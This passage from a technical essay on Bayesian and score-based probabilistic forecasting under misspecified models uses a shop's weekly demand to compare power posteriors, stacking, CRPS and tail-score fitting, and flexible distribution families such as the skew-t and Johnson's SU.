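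The complicated curves in the posterior all pass close to zero at $x=0$, where half the data are, and disagree elsewhere. Their average is a predictive distribution that, like the true one, is narrow at $x=0$ and wider elsewhere. No single member of the model can vary in width like this, because each has a constant variance. The average therefore has a better log score than the best single member, and Bayes' rule favors a good log score.

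This makes the example less alarming for probabilistic forecasting than the paper's title suggests. Grünwald and van Ommen write that standard Bayesian inference is fine for someone interested in the log score. The problem harms point predictions, judged by squared error, and the model's estimate of how large those errors will be. The paper also leaves open whether the problem occurs in real data.

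### Raising the likelihood to a power

Their remedy is to weaken the influence of the data on the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$, also called the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\, f(y \mid \theta)^{\eta} .$$

A power of 1 gives the ordinary posterior and a power of 0 returns the prior. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) interprets the power $\eta$ as changing the effective sample size from $n$ to $\eta n$.

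Choosing the power takes some care. A Bayesian might forecast each observation from the earlier ones and pick the power with the best total log score. In the regression example this gives a power close to 1, because the average over curves already scores well. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm instead maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_{\theta \sim p_\eta(\cdot \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}\big[\log f(y_i \mid \theta)\big],$$

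which is the score that the forecaster would expect from drawing one curve at random from the posterior and using it alone. If the curves nearly agree, this is close to the ordinary log score. If they disagree, it is lower, so SafeBayes selects a smaller power. With 100 data points in the polynomial example it chose a power of about 0.4, and the fitted curve then predicted well.

In the shop's normal model with ten weeks of data, raising the likelihood to the power of one half increases the 95% stock level from 138 to 150. With 1,000 weeks, it increases the 99.9% level only from 162.0 to 162.2, although heavy-tailed demand requires 218. The posterior, based on 500 effective observations, is still very narrow and centred on the same wrong curve.

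McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, studied the effect of raising the likelihood to a power. They proved that, for any fixed range of positive powers, the predictive distribution approaches the plug-in forecast as data accumulate, whether or not the family is right, provided that the posterior concentrates. In simulations with powers from 0.01 to 100, the distance between the forecast and the truth hardly varied with the power, even in samples of moderate size. In small samples, cross-validation mostly chose an extreme power, which ignored either the data or the parameter uncertainty altogether. They conclude that a power on the likelihood cannot restore calibration under misspecification, though it can improve forecasts from small samples.

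Their theorem does not cover the coarsened posteriors of the 2015 paper, which never concentrate because the power falls as the sample grows. But coarsening does not solve the shop's problem either. If the effective sample size stayed at five, the normal model's forecast would remain a Student's t with four degrees of freedom, however many sales the shop recorded. The shop would stock 152 units for a 95% target and 276 for 99.9%, far above the 127 and 218 it needs. The forecast would have heavy tails again, but the forecaster's choice of power would determine their weight, not the sales record.

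Wu and Martin apply the power to the density of the new outcome instead. Their predictive distribution is

$$f_\eta(z \mid y) \propto \int f(z \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta ,$$

which still depends on $\eta$ after the posterior has concentrated. To tune it, they resample the data many times, compute the forecast quantile from each resample, and count how many of the original observations fall below it. They adjust $\eta$ until this share equals the nominal one.

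The method works well for a single quantile. In one simulation, the data were log-normal and the model was a gamma distribution with a fixed shape. Before tuning, the upper limits with nominal coverage of 90%, 95% and 99% covered 87.2%, 87.6% and 93.9% of outcomes. After tuning, they covered 90.8%, 94.3% and 98.9%.

However, the tuning needs a different power for each quantile. For a normal model and Laplace data, Wu and Martin's formula gives a power of 1.27 at the 0.90 quantile, 1.02 at the 0.95 quantile and 0.71 at the 0.99 quantile. Raising a normal density to a power only changes its width, and no single width is right at every quantile. Wu and Martin say they aim for calibration at a chosen level, not a good approximation of the whole distribution. That may be enough for a shop with one service target, but not for a forecaster who has to publish a full distribution.

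### Averaging models and stacking them

A forecaster who is unsure of the family can fit several. *Bayesian model averaging* treats the choice of model as another unknown and weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability:

$$p(z \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(z \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y) .$$

Weighting models by their posterior probabilities is the right answer if one of the models is true. If none is, the log odds between models behave like the log odds between parameter values, and the weight eventually goes to the single model closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

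Suppose the shop runs promotions in a random 40% of weeks and the forecaster has no record of them. Demand has a mean of 80 in ordinary weeks and 120 in promotion weeks, and is normal with standard deviation 20 in both. The forecaster's two candidate models are these two normals. On average, the log odds in favour of the ordinary-week model grow by 0.4 a week. At that rate, the odds reach almost 500 million to one after 50 weeks, even though the other model is right in two weeks out of five. If the shop used the ordinary-week model to try to meet demand in 95% of weeks, it would stock 113 units and meet demand in only 71% of weeks.

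Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose the weights by the score of the combined forecast. With the log score, their weights maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(w_1 q_{1i} + \dots + w_K q_{Ki}\big),$$

where $q_{ki}$ is the density that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ when fitted to all the other observations. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Leaving each observation out stops a model from earning weight by overfitting. Refitting every model $n$ times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues approximate the left-out forecasts by reweighting the simulations from a single fit. In the promotion example, the stacking weights approach 0.6 and 0.4, which reproduces the true distribution, and the shop stocks 143 units and meets its target.

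Stacking is also less sensitive to vague priors. Yao and colleagues consider a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1, with a normal prior of standard deviation 10. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the model's forecast, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10 or 100. Stacking weights depend only on the forecasts, so they would barely change.

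A stacked forecast is still limited by the distributions it combines. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) notes that a weighted sum of distributions cannot reproduce a true distribution that arises in another way, such as by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities. For example, if total demand is the sum of online and in-store sales, no weighting of the online and in-store models will give the distribution of total demand. Stacking also cannot narrow the forecast if every candidate is too wide.

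The same idea can work inside one family. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is the distribution $Q$ over parameters that maximises

$$\int \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(y_i \mid \theta)\, dQ(\theta) - \frac{1}{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p),$$

where $p$ is the prior. As $n$ grows, the penalty for departing from the prior disappears. The first term is an average of the members' scores, and an average is highest when all the weight is on the best member. They move the logarithm outside the integral:

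$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \int f(y_i \mid \theta)\, dQ(\theta) - \frac{1}{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) .$$

This approach optimizes the score of the averaged forecast. When the model is misspecified, the best $Q$ can stay spread out no matter how much data arrives. In the Student's t example, the distribution is a mixture of normals, so a suitable $Q$ over the variance of a normal model reproduces the heavy tails exactly. In effect, the forecaster has replaced the normal family with the much larger family of normal mixtures.

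The new posterior has no explicit density and cannot be updated by a simple rule when another observation arrives. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, made it easier to compute by approximating $Q$ with $m$ parameter values and sampling them jointly with standard algorithms. Their bound on the forecast's expected loss contains a term that shrinks with the sample size, a term of order $1/m$, and the loss of the best possible mixture, which does not shrink. For example, no mixture of normals with variance 1 has a variance below 1.

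### Checking the model

The posterior compares members of the family only with one another, so it cannot reveal that all of them fit badly. *Posterior predictive checks* do this separately. The forecaster draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a replicated data set $y^{\mathrm{rep}}$ as long as the real one, and repeats this many times. A test quantity $T$ summarises the feature of interest, and the posterior predictive p-value is

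$$P\big(T(y^{\mathrm{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big).$$

A value near 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data in that respect.

The sample standard deviation is a useless test quantity for the normal model because the fit already matches it. The largest deviation from the mean is much better. In 1,000 weeks of the heavy-tailed demand, there is a 96% chance that at least one week lies more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.06% for normal demand. But ten weeks are too few for this check, since no value in a sample of ten can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the sample mean, whatever the true distribution.

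Critics have long called these p-values conservative because they flag bad models too rarely. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, connects this weakness to enlarging models. A larger model is an expansion of the original if fixing the extra parameters at some value gives back the original. For instance, the negative binomial expands the Poisson, which it approaches as its extra parameter goes to infinity. Cademartori's bounds suggest that as a model gains parameters, either the parameters become harder to estimate or misfit becomes harder to detect.

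In the simplest example, an analyst adds a second predictor to a regression on two observations. If the two predictors are uncorrelated, the original coefficient is as easy to estimate as before, but a check of the model's fit has less power on average. If they are strongly correlated, the coefficient becomes harder to estimate instead. Cademartori warns that the bounds may be loose and does not advise against expanding models, but passing a check is not strong evidence that a large model fits.

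### Making the family larger

The most direct way to make a Bayesian model flexible is to put a prior on its shape parameters. The forecaster replaces the normal with a Student's t, puts a prior on the degrees of freedom $\nu$, and averages over $\nu$ along with the other parameters. According to Jewson, Bayesians have traditionally recommended heavy-tailed models to limit the influence of outliers on the other parameters. A forecaster has another reason to use them, because the shop needs to predict the outliers too. For the same reason, methods designed to ignore outliers may be unsuitable for forecasting the tails.

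With heavy-tailed demand, the Student's t with $\nu = 3$ gains an average of 0.195 in log score per week over the best normal. This adds up to 19.5 over 100 weeks, which is overwhelming evidence for the Student's t, but only 1.95 over ten weeks. Most of the gain comes from weeks more than three standard deviations from the centre, and there is an 87% chance that ten weeks will include none. The prior on $\nu$ then largely determines the tails, which is why some forecasters use priors that shrink shape parameters towards a simpler family.

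A *nonparametric prior* spreads probability over a very large set of distributions. A common choice is the Dirichlet process mixture, a weighted sum of infinitely many curves, usually normal, in which a few carry nearly all the weight. The data influence how many curves matter, so the forecast can be skewed or have several peaks. In Wu and Martin's log-normal simulation, a version of this method covered 91.1%, 94.7% and 99.2% of outcomes at the three nominal levels, about as good as their tuned gamma model. It also reached nominal coverage with very heavy-tailed Pareto data, but its limits appeared too high for one extreme value distribution. Wu and Martin note that the usual versions, with normal curves and a thin-tailed prior on where the curves lie, suit only data whose tails are not too heavy.

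*Density Forecasts in Panel Data Models* (Liu, 2020) uses such a prior where there are many units but little data on each. It forecasts the employment of young firms, each observed for only a few years. A firm's outcome depends on its previous outcome, a fixed skill level and a random shock. Liu used a nonparametric prior to estimate the distribution of skill from all the firms together, and proved that the forecasts converge to those one would make knowing this distribution and the parameters common to all firms. The forecasts also had better log scores than those with parametric priors, in simulations and for the real firms. However, the model still assumes that each firm's shocks are normal, so its forecasts would again have the wrong shape if the shocks were heavy-tailed.

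### Is a larger model a full answer?

A committed Bayesian can reply that this argument does not count against Bayesian forecasting, because forecasters who doubt that demand is normal should have included that doubt in the prior. Bayes' rule would then handle uncertainty about the shape in the same way as uncertainty about the other parameters, without special powers or weights. Martin, Frazier and colleagues take roughly this position. They think a good Bayesian lists every source of uncertainty, including alternative models where possible, and can often test the remaining assumptions. Yao and colleagues would also prefer a larger model that contains all the candidates as special cases, but they recommend stacking because such a model can be hard to build and compute.

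The larger model is still a restricted family of distributions. A Student's t is symmetric for every $\nu$, so putting a prior on $\nu$ does not let it fit skewed demand. A nonparametric prior removes the symmetry restriction, but the model usually keeps other assumptions, such as independence between weeks. Jewson points out that even very complex models can be misspecified and may be harder to interpret and compute.

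The objection is correct, but a forecaster should care more about the size of the remaining error than about whether the model is exactly true. The Laplace family is also wrong for the Student's t demand, yet its closest member has a divergence of only 0.017, compared with 0.195 for the normal. Using that member, the shop would stock 129 units for a 95% target and 150 for 99%, when it should stock 127 and 152. A better family can therefore remove most of the error without being true. For a 99.9% target, though, the Laplace forecast gives 179 units when the shop needs 218.

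## Fitting a wrong distribution to the score that matters

Adding shape parameters is one way to reduce the error from a wrong family. A forecaster can also keep the simple family and choose its parameters by the score that matters for the decision. This is called optimum score estimation, and it takes the parameters with the best average score on past data,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(F_\theta, y_i),$$

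where $S$ is a proper score with its sign set so that higher is better. With the log score this is maximum likelihood.

In large samples the choice of score matters only if the family is wrong, because each score then has its own pseudo-true parameters.

### Likelihood and CRPS give different widths

For a normal distribution centred in the right place, maximum likelihood chooses the $\sigma$ that satisfies $E[(Y-\mu)^2] = \sigma^2$. Differentiating the expected CRPS with respect to $\sigma$ gives a different condition,

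$$E\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(Y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right] = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If the data are normal, the same $\sigma$ satisfies both the likelihood condition and the CRPS condition. If the data have heavy tails, the two conditions give different values of $\sigma$, because a very distant outcome adds its whole squared distance to the likelihood condition but almost nothing to the CRPS condition.

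For the shop's heavy-tailed demand, fitting a normal distribution by likelihood gives a standard deviation of 20 units, while fitting it by CRPS gives 14.4. In standardised units, the expected CRPS is 0.490 for the likelihood fit, 0.479 for the CRPS fit and 0.477 for the true distribution, so the CRPS fit removes most of the loss from using the wrong shape. However, its log score is 0.133 worse than the likelihood fit's. Its 50% interval covers 53.9% of weeks, much closer to 50% than the likelihood fit's 67.3%, but its 99% interval covers only 95.1%, compared with 97.9% for the likelihood fit.

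### A score for one tail

A forecaster who cares mainly about high demand needs a score that concentrates on it. But giving more weight to the weeks in which demand turned out high makes the score improper. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* fitted truncated normal distributions to wind speeds at 124 British stations with such a score, weighting the CRPS by how high the observed wind was. On the windiest days the CRPS was 26% better than with ordinary CRPS fitting. But the model predicted strong winds far too often, and its Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability of strong wind, was 18% worse over all days.

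The *censored likelihood score*, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk introduced in 2011, avoids this problem. For a region of interest $A$, such as demand above a threshold, it is

$$S_A(F, y) = \begin{cases} \log f(y) & \text{if } y \in A,\\ \log P_F(Y \notin A) & \text{if } y \notin A.\end{cases}$$

Inside the region, this is the ordinary log score. Outside it, the score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome outside the region. For example, let $A$ be demand above 120. Under the shop's normal forecast with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, sales of 130 score −5.04, while sales of 60 and 110 both score −0.17. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of high demand scores slightly lower in every week without high demand, which keeps the score proper.

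The table shows the normal distribution that best fits the heavy-tailed demand under each of three scores, given unlimited data. The tail score covers the highest tenth of demand.

| Fitted to | Mean | Standard deviation | 0.05 quantile | Stock for 95% | Stock for 99% | Stock for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 100 | 20 | 67 | 133 | 147 | 162 |
| CRPS | 100 | 14.4 | 76 | 124 | 134 | 145 |
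| Tail score | 68 | 38.8 | 4 | 132 | 158 | 188 |
| True demand | 100 | 20 | 73 | 127 | 152 | 218 |

Fitting to the tail moves the centre of the normal down to 68 units and nearly doubles its width, so its upper part resembles the true tail. The resulting distribution describes ordinary weeks very badly. The tail fit improves the tail score by 0.062 per week over the likelihood fit and brings the 99.9% stock level much closer to the truth. But it overshoots the 99% level by about as much as the likelihood fit undershoots it, and the 95% level hardly changes. The score averages over the whole tail, so it can improve without every tail quantile improving.

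A shop with a single 95% target could fit a normal distribution by minimising its own costs, which are 9.50 for each missed sale and 0.50 for each unsold unit. With enough data, this gives exactly 127 units. But the costs determine only that one quantile, so every normal with $\mu + 1.645\sigma = 127$ does equally well, and the assumed shape no longer helps with the estimate. The shop then has to estimate the quantile from raw frequencies, and ten weeks of sales are too few for that.

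### Does tail fitting improve forecasts?

Martin and colleagues tested this in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* with simulated financial returns. Their forecaster uses an ARCH(1) model, in which the variance depends on the size of the previous surprise:

$$y_t = \theta_1 + \sigma_t\varepsilon_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \theta_2 + \theta_3(y_{t-1}-\theta_1)^2,$$

with normal errors $\varepsilon_t$. The true process is a GARCH model, whose variance also depends on its own previous value,

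$$\sigma_t^2 = 1 + 0.2\,y_{t-1}^2 + 0.7\,\sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

and its errors follow a Student's t distribution. The forecaster therefore has both the wrong family and the wrong dynamics.

They fitted the model to 1,000 observations, forecast the next one, added that observation to the data and refitted, repeating these steps until they had 5,000 forecasts. They did this for each of six fitting scores. The table gives average results for four of them when the errors have three degrees of freedom. Higher values are better, except for the CRPS.

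| Fitted to | Log score | CRPS | Tail score, lowest 10% | Tail score, highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −2.335 | 1.248 | −0.568 | −0.574 |
| CRPS | −2.452 | 1.233 | −0.625 | −0.654 |
| Lowest 10% | −2.752 | 2.120 | −0.520 | −0.960 |
| Highest 10% | −2.736 | 2.093 | −0.957 | −0.513 |

Each fit does best on the score used to fit it. Fitting to the lowest 10% raises the score for that tail from −0.568 to −0.520, but lowers the log score from −2.335 to −2.752 and makes forecasts of the opposite tail much worse.

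The gain from fitting to the tail depends on how wrong the model is. With ten degrees of freedom, fitting to the lowest 10% improves the score on that tail only from −0.533 to −0.530, and with 30 degrees of freedom the improvement is 0.001. When Martin and colleagues generated the data from the ARCH model itself, the tail fit scored −0.377 on the tail it was fitted to, slightly worse than the likelihood fit's −0.376.

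### The model must be able to move

Martin and colleagues then fixed the model's mean $\theta_1$ at its true value, zero, and changed nothing else. With three degrees of freedom, fitting to the lowest 10% now gave a score of −0.565 on that tail, barely better than the −0.568 from likelihood. Fitting to the highest 10% did slightly better on the same lower tail, with −0.564. The model was still badly misspecified, but the choice of score made almost no difference.

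They explain that a model with a fixed mean cannot shift towards extreme returns to give them a high density. A fixed mean also limits how well the normal can fit the tail of the shop's demand. The likelihood fit already gives demand in the top tenth a probability of 17% instead of 10%. Widening the normal would put more density on very high demand, but would also raise that 17%. If the mean is free, the normal can move down as it widens, and the probability falls to 9.5%. If the mean stays at 100, the best standard deviation for the tail score is 21.4 instead of 20, and the score improves by only 0.002, compared with 0.062 when the mean is free.

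So tail fitting helps only if the model is wrong and some change in its parameters can bring it closer to the truth in the region that the score covers. Martin and colleagues admit that this is hard to know in advance, but a forecaster can fit the model both ways and compare the results on later data.

They did this for daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, with 3,560 forecasts from 2006 to 2020. For a GARCH model with normal errors, fitting to the lowest 10% improved that tail score from −0.359 to −0.337 but lowered the log score from −1.566 to −2.257. For a crude model with a constant normal distribution, the tail score improved more, from −0.475 to −0.403. But the GARCH model fitted by likelihood still had a better tail score than the crude model fitted to the tail, so for these returns, modelling the changing variance improved the tail score more than fitting to the tail did.

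### Focused Bayesian prediction

The same idea has a Bayesian form. Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, replace the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with the total score of the model's one-step forecasts:

$$p_w(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\left[w_n \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} S(P_\theta^t, y_{t+1})\right].$$

Here $P_\theta^t$ is the forecast that the model with parameters $\theta$ makes at time $t$. The forecaster averages these forecasts over this posterior as usual. With the log score, setting $w_n = 1$ gives ordinary Bayesian forecasting, and setting $w_n$ to another constant gives a power posterior.

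The constant $w_n$ sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. If it tends to any positive number as the sample grows, the posterior concentrates on the parameters with the best expected score, and the forecast approaches the one from optimum score estimation. The constant therefore matters mainly in small samples. Changing the score can change which parameters the posterior concentrates on, while raising the likelihood to a power cannot.

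For the censored likelihood score, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues use $w_n = 1$, because the score is the log-likelihood of data recorded only inside the region. The CRPS has no such natural scale. If the shop counted sales in dozens, every CRPS would shrink by a factor of twelve, and with a fixed $w_n$ the data would have less influence on the posterior. For the CRPS, they set $w_n$ to the ratio of the total log score to the total CRPS, each averaged over the ordinary posterior, so that the new posterior narrows at a similar rate to the ordinary one. This ratio also depends on the units. If an analyst measured returns as fractions instead of percentages, the log densities could become positive and the ratio negative, and the update would favour the worst forecasts.

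Their simulation used returns with changing variance and a long left tail. They started with 500 observations and made 2,000 forecasts. For an ARCH model with normal errors, focusing on the highest 10% of returns raised the score for that tail from −0.275 to −0.240. Focusing on the lowest 10% raised its score by less, from −0.409 to −0.394. The update focused on high returns had a much worse log score than ordinary Bayes, −3.01 compared with −1.36. For a more flexible mixture of two models, the same update raised the score for high returns by only 0.004 and barely lowered the log score.

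They also forecast 2,000 daily returns for both the S&P 500 and a US dollar index. One test counted how often returns fell beyond a forecast quantile. For the S&P 500 and the ARCH model, returns fell below the 0.10 quantile on 8.1% of days with ordinary Bayes and on 9.6% with the update focused on the lowest 10%. They rose above the 0.90 quantile on 6.0% of days with ordinary Bayes and on 7.8% with the update focused on the highest 10%, which is closer to the correct 10% but still significantly off. With the update focused on the lowest 10%, returns rose above the 0.90 quantile on only 0.8% of days.

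Their largest test used the 23,000 yearly series from the 2018 M4 forecasting competition. They took the organisers' exponential smoothing model, which has normal errors, and updated it with the competition's interval score. This score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower is better. The median score fell from 15.5 with maximum likelihood to 14.7. The mean fell from 34.9 to 34.0, still far above the median because some forecasts remained very poor. The focused method scored best on 5,823 series, more than any of the other four methods. But the competition's winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, had a mean score of 23.9.

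### Using the gap between two fits as a warning

When the model is right, all proper scores lead to the same fit given enough data, so a large gap between two fits is evidence that the model is wrong. Meteorologists often fit their models by minimising the CRPS, and many had found that this gave sharper and better calibrated forecasts than maximum likelihood, although statistical theory favours likelihood when the model is right. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) used the same reasoning to explain this finding in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*.

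One study compared likelihood and CRPS fits for temperature forecasts at 11 places in central Europe, 6 to 96 hours ahead, using data from 2011 to 2016. Its basic model is a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation depend on the average and spread of 50 runs of a weather model. At an Alpine station, the two fits clearly differed for some forecast horizons. One day ahead, the likelihood fit's 90% intervals contained too many outcomes, and its PIT histogram was humped. The CRPS fit's intervals contained too few, and its histogram was W-shaped, flatter in the middle but with higher peaks near the ends.

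The shop's demand shows the same pattern. A nominal 90% interval covers 93.5% of weeks with the likelihood fit and 86.8% with the CRPS fit, because the normal distribution's tails are too light.

When Gebetsberger and colleagues replaced the normal with a Student's t distribution, the CRPS and likelihood fits almost coincided, and the histogram for the Alpine station became nearly flat. They concluded that finding a better distribution mattered more than choosing between CRPS and likelihood. A simulation with data from a logistic distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal, supported this. The two normal fits differed, and their histograms were still W-shaped with 50,000 observations, while both logistic fits recovered the true coefficients.

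This check is easy to run, but a gap between the two fits does not show what caused it. As with a PIT histogram, ignoring changes in the variance can produce the same result as assuming the wrong family. The two fits can also agree when the family is wrong, because each score imposes only one condition on the width and a non-normal distribution can satisfy both.

Chance also produces a gap between the two estimated standard deviations. If demand is normal, this gap has a standard deviation of about $0.34\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3% of $\sigma$ with 100 weeks of data but roughly 11% with ten. A small shop could therefore easily see a sizeable gap even when the normal distribution is correct.

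### What the remedy costs

Maximum likelihood uses the data most efficiently when the family is right. For normal data, the CRPS estimate of the standard deviation has a variance about 24% larger than the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) found that the CRPS estimates were only slightly more scattered in 1,000 simulated samples of 500 observations. The loss of efficiency can be larger in other models. In *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013), which deals with extremes at several places at once, the CRPS estimates were about half as efficient as maximum likelihood in the simplest case.

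Tail scores lose more precision because they use the exact values of only a few observations. Suppose demand is normal and the shop fits its normal distribution to the highest tenth of demand. With 100 weeks of data, about ten weeks fall in that range, and the standard error of the 99% stock level is about 6 units, compared with 4 for maximum likelihood. If demand is heavy-tailed instead, maximum likelihood puts this stock level about 6 units too low, even with unlimited data. With 100 weeks, the extra estimation error is therefore not small compared with the bias the shop hopes to remove.

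Verifying that tail fitting helps also takes a long record. Martin and colleagues worked out how many forecasts a standard test needs to detect that one fit is better than another. The number is proportional to the variance of the score differences divided by the square of their mean. In the simulation with three degrees of freedom, about 20 forecasts were enough to distinguish a fit to one tail from a fit to the other, but showing that a tail fit beat a likelihood fit on the tail score required more than 1,500. Collecting 1,500 weekly sales forecasts would take about 29 years.

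A forecast may have several users, which is a more basic difficulty. The shop's buyer cares about high demand, but the manager who schedules staff for quiet weeks needs the lower quantiles. The normal distribution fitted to the upper tail puts the 0.05 quantile at 4 units, when it should be 73. The shop could issue a separate forecast for each purpose, but the forecasts would contradict each other, and someone would have to refit one whenever its purpose changed.

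A compromise is to fit the parameters to a weighted sum of an ordinary score and a tail score. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* tried this on British wind speeds and also tried adding a direct penalty for miscalibration in the tail. It found that such changes could make forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but forecasts of ordinary winds worse. With standard fitting, none of its models was calibrated in the tail, from simple parametric distributions to more flexible neural networks that generate samples.

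## How flexible distribution families are built

A normal distribution is a symmetric bell curve whichever score the forecaster uses to fit it, so a skewed or heavy-tailed forecast requires a family with shape parameters. In *On Families of Distributions With Shape Parameters*, Jones reviews general techniques for building families with one, two or possibly three shape parameters. Statisticians can add parameters to a known density, transform a normal variable, mix several simple distributions, or write down the quantile function directly. Each construction restricts the shapes the family can take, especially in the far tail.

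### Adding parameters to a known density

The Student's t family adds one parameter to the normal. With $z = (y-\mu)/s$, its density is

$$f(y) = \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{s\sqrt{\pi\nu}\;\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)}\left(1+\frac{z^2}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The Student t distribution has centre $\mu$, scale $s$ and degrees of freedom $\nu$, which set the weight of the tails. Far from the centre, its density falls as the power law $|z|^{-(\nu+1)}$, where $z = (y-\mu)/s$, much more slowly than the normal's $e^{-z^2/2}$. As $\nu$ grows, the curve approaches the normal. No value of $\nu$ makes it skewed or gives it lighter tails than the normal.

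The exponential power family is symmetric and can have lighter tails than the normal distribution. Its density is proportional to $e^{-|z|^\beta}$, so $\beta = 2$ gives the normal, $\beta = 1$ gives the Laplace distribution, and values above 2 give the lighter tails.

To add skewness, a forecaster can stretch one side of a symmetric density $f_0$ and compress the other:

$$f(z) = \frac{2}{\kappa + 1/\kappa}\begin{cases} f_0(\kappa z) & z < 0,\\ f_0(z/\kappa) & z \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

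If $\kappa = 1$, $f_0$ is unchanged. If $\kappa = 1.5$, the right side is 2.25 times as wide as the left and holds 69% of the probability. Using the Student's t as $f_0$ gives one version of the *skew-t*, with four parameters. Because both sides have the same $\nu$, this version cannot combine a power-law tail on the right with a thin tail on the left.

Azzalini's method instead multiplies the density by a smooth step. Applying it to the normal gives the skew-normal density $2\varphi(z)\Phi(\alpha z)$, where $\alpha$ controls the skewness and $\alpha = 0$ gives the normal. The skewness (the average cubed deviation in standard-deviation units) cannot exceed 0.995. The gamma distribution used for the shop's skewed demand has a skewness of 1, slightly more than the skew-normal allows. Azzalini's skew-t, which applies the same idea to Student's t, can be more skewed.

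Bekker, Wagener and Arashi (2023), in *In search of the perfect fit*, compared such methods and found drawbacks in most of them. Azzalini's method makes one tail thinner without making the other heavier, and its location parameter is not the mean, the median or the mode. Another skew-t, by Jones, has different tail weights on the two sides but cannot have lighter tails than the normal. Of the 14 general methods they compared, they rated only the two-piece normal's parameters as fully interpretable. This method stretches one side of a normal, as described above, and has no parameter for tail weight.

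For outcomes that must be positive, the *generalised gamma* adds a parameter to the gamma density:

$$f(y) = \frac{c}{a\,\Gamma(k)}\left(\frac{y}{a}\right)^{ck-1} e^{-(y/a)^c}, \qquad y > 0.$$

Here $a$ is the scale and $k$ and $c$ are shape parameters. Setting $c = 1$ gives the gamma, and setting $k = 1$ gives the Weibull, a common model for lifetimes and wind speeds. The shop's skewed demand has $a = 25$, $k = 4$ and $c = 1$. Lowering $c$ makes the right tail heavier, but the tail never becomes a power law. Each shape parameter changes both the skewness and the tail.

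Counts need their own families. The Poisson distribution gives $k$ sales the probability $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$, and its variance always equals its mean. If the Poisson mean itself varies from week to week according to a gamma distribution with mean $\mu$ and shape $r$, sales follow a *negative binomial*:

$$P(k) = \frac{\Gamma(k+r)}{k!\,\Gamma(r)}\left(\frac{r}{r+\mu}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{\mu}{r+\mu}\right)^{k}.$$

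The variance is now $\mu + \mu^2/r$. For the shop's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20, this gives $r = 33.3$. The shop then needs about 135 units to meet a 95% target, compared with 117 under the Poisson. The negative binomial cannot have a variance below its mean, and its mean and variance determine its skewness.

### Transforming a normal variable

Johnson proposed another approach in 1949. The *Johnson's SU distribution* starts from a standard normal variable $Z$ and stretches its tails with a hyperbolic sine:

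$$Y = \xi + \lambda \sinh\left(\frac{Z-\gamma}{\delta}\right), \qquad \sinh x = \frac{e^x - e^{-x}}{2}.$$

Near zero, $\sinh x$ is almost equal to $x$, so the middle of the distribution changes little. Further out it grows exponentially. The location is $\xi$, the scale $\lambda$, and $\gamma$ controls the skewness. A smaller $\delta$ makes the tails heavier. Solving for $Z$ and applying the usual rule for a change of variable gives the density

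$$f(y) = \frac{\delta}{\lambda\sqrt{2\pi}\sqrt{1+x^2}}\exp\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\gamma+\delta\sinh^{-1}x\right)^2\right], \qquad x = \frac{y-\xi}{\lambda}.$$

The quantiles are even simpler, because the transformation is increasing. The forecaster takes the normal quantile and transforms it.

With $\xi = 0$, $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0$ and $\delta = 1$, the transformation is $Y = \sinh Z$. The 95% quantile of the standard normal is 1.645, so the 95% quantile of $Y$ is $\sinh 1.645 = 2.494$. The variance of $Y$ is $(e^2-1)/2 = 3.195$ and its standard deviation is 1.787, so this quantile lies $2.494/1.787 = 1.40$ standard deviations above the mean. The 99% quantile is $\sinh 2.326 = 5.071$, which is 2.84 standard deviations above the mean. The corresponding values for the normal are 1.645 and 2.326. For the same standard deviation, $Y$ therefore has a lower 95% quantile and a higher 99%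 quantile than the normal, as the heavy-tailed Student's t did.

The table gives quantiles for other parameter values, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

| Distribution | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.64 | 0 | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| $\gamma=0$, $\delta=2$ | −1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| $\gamma=0$, $\delta=1$ | −1.40 | 0 | 1.40 | 2.84 | 6.14 |
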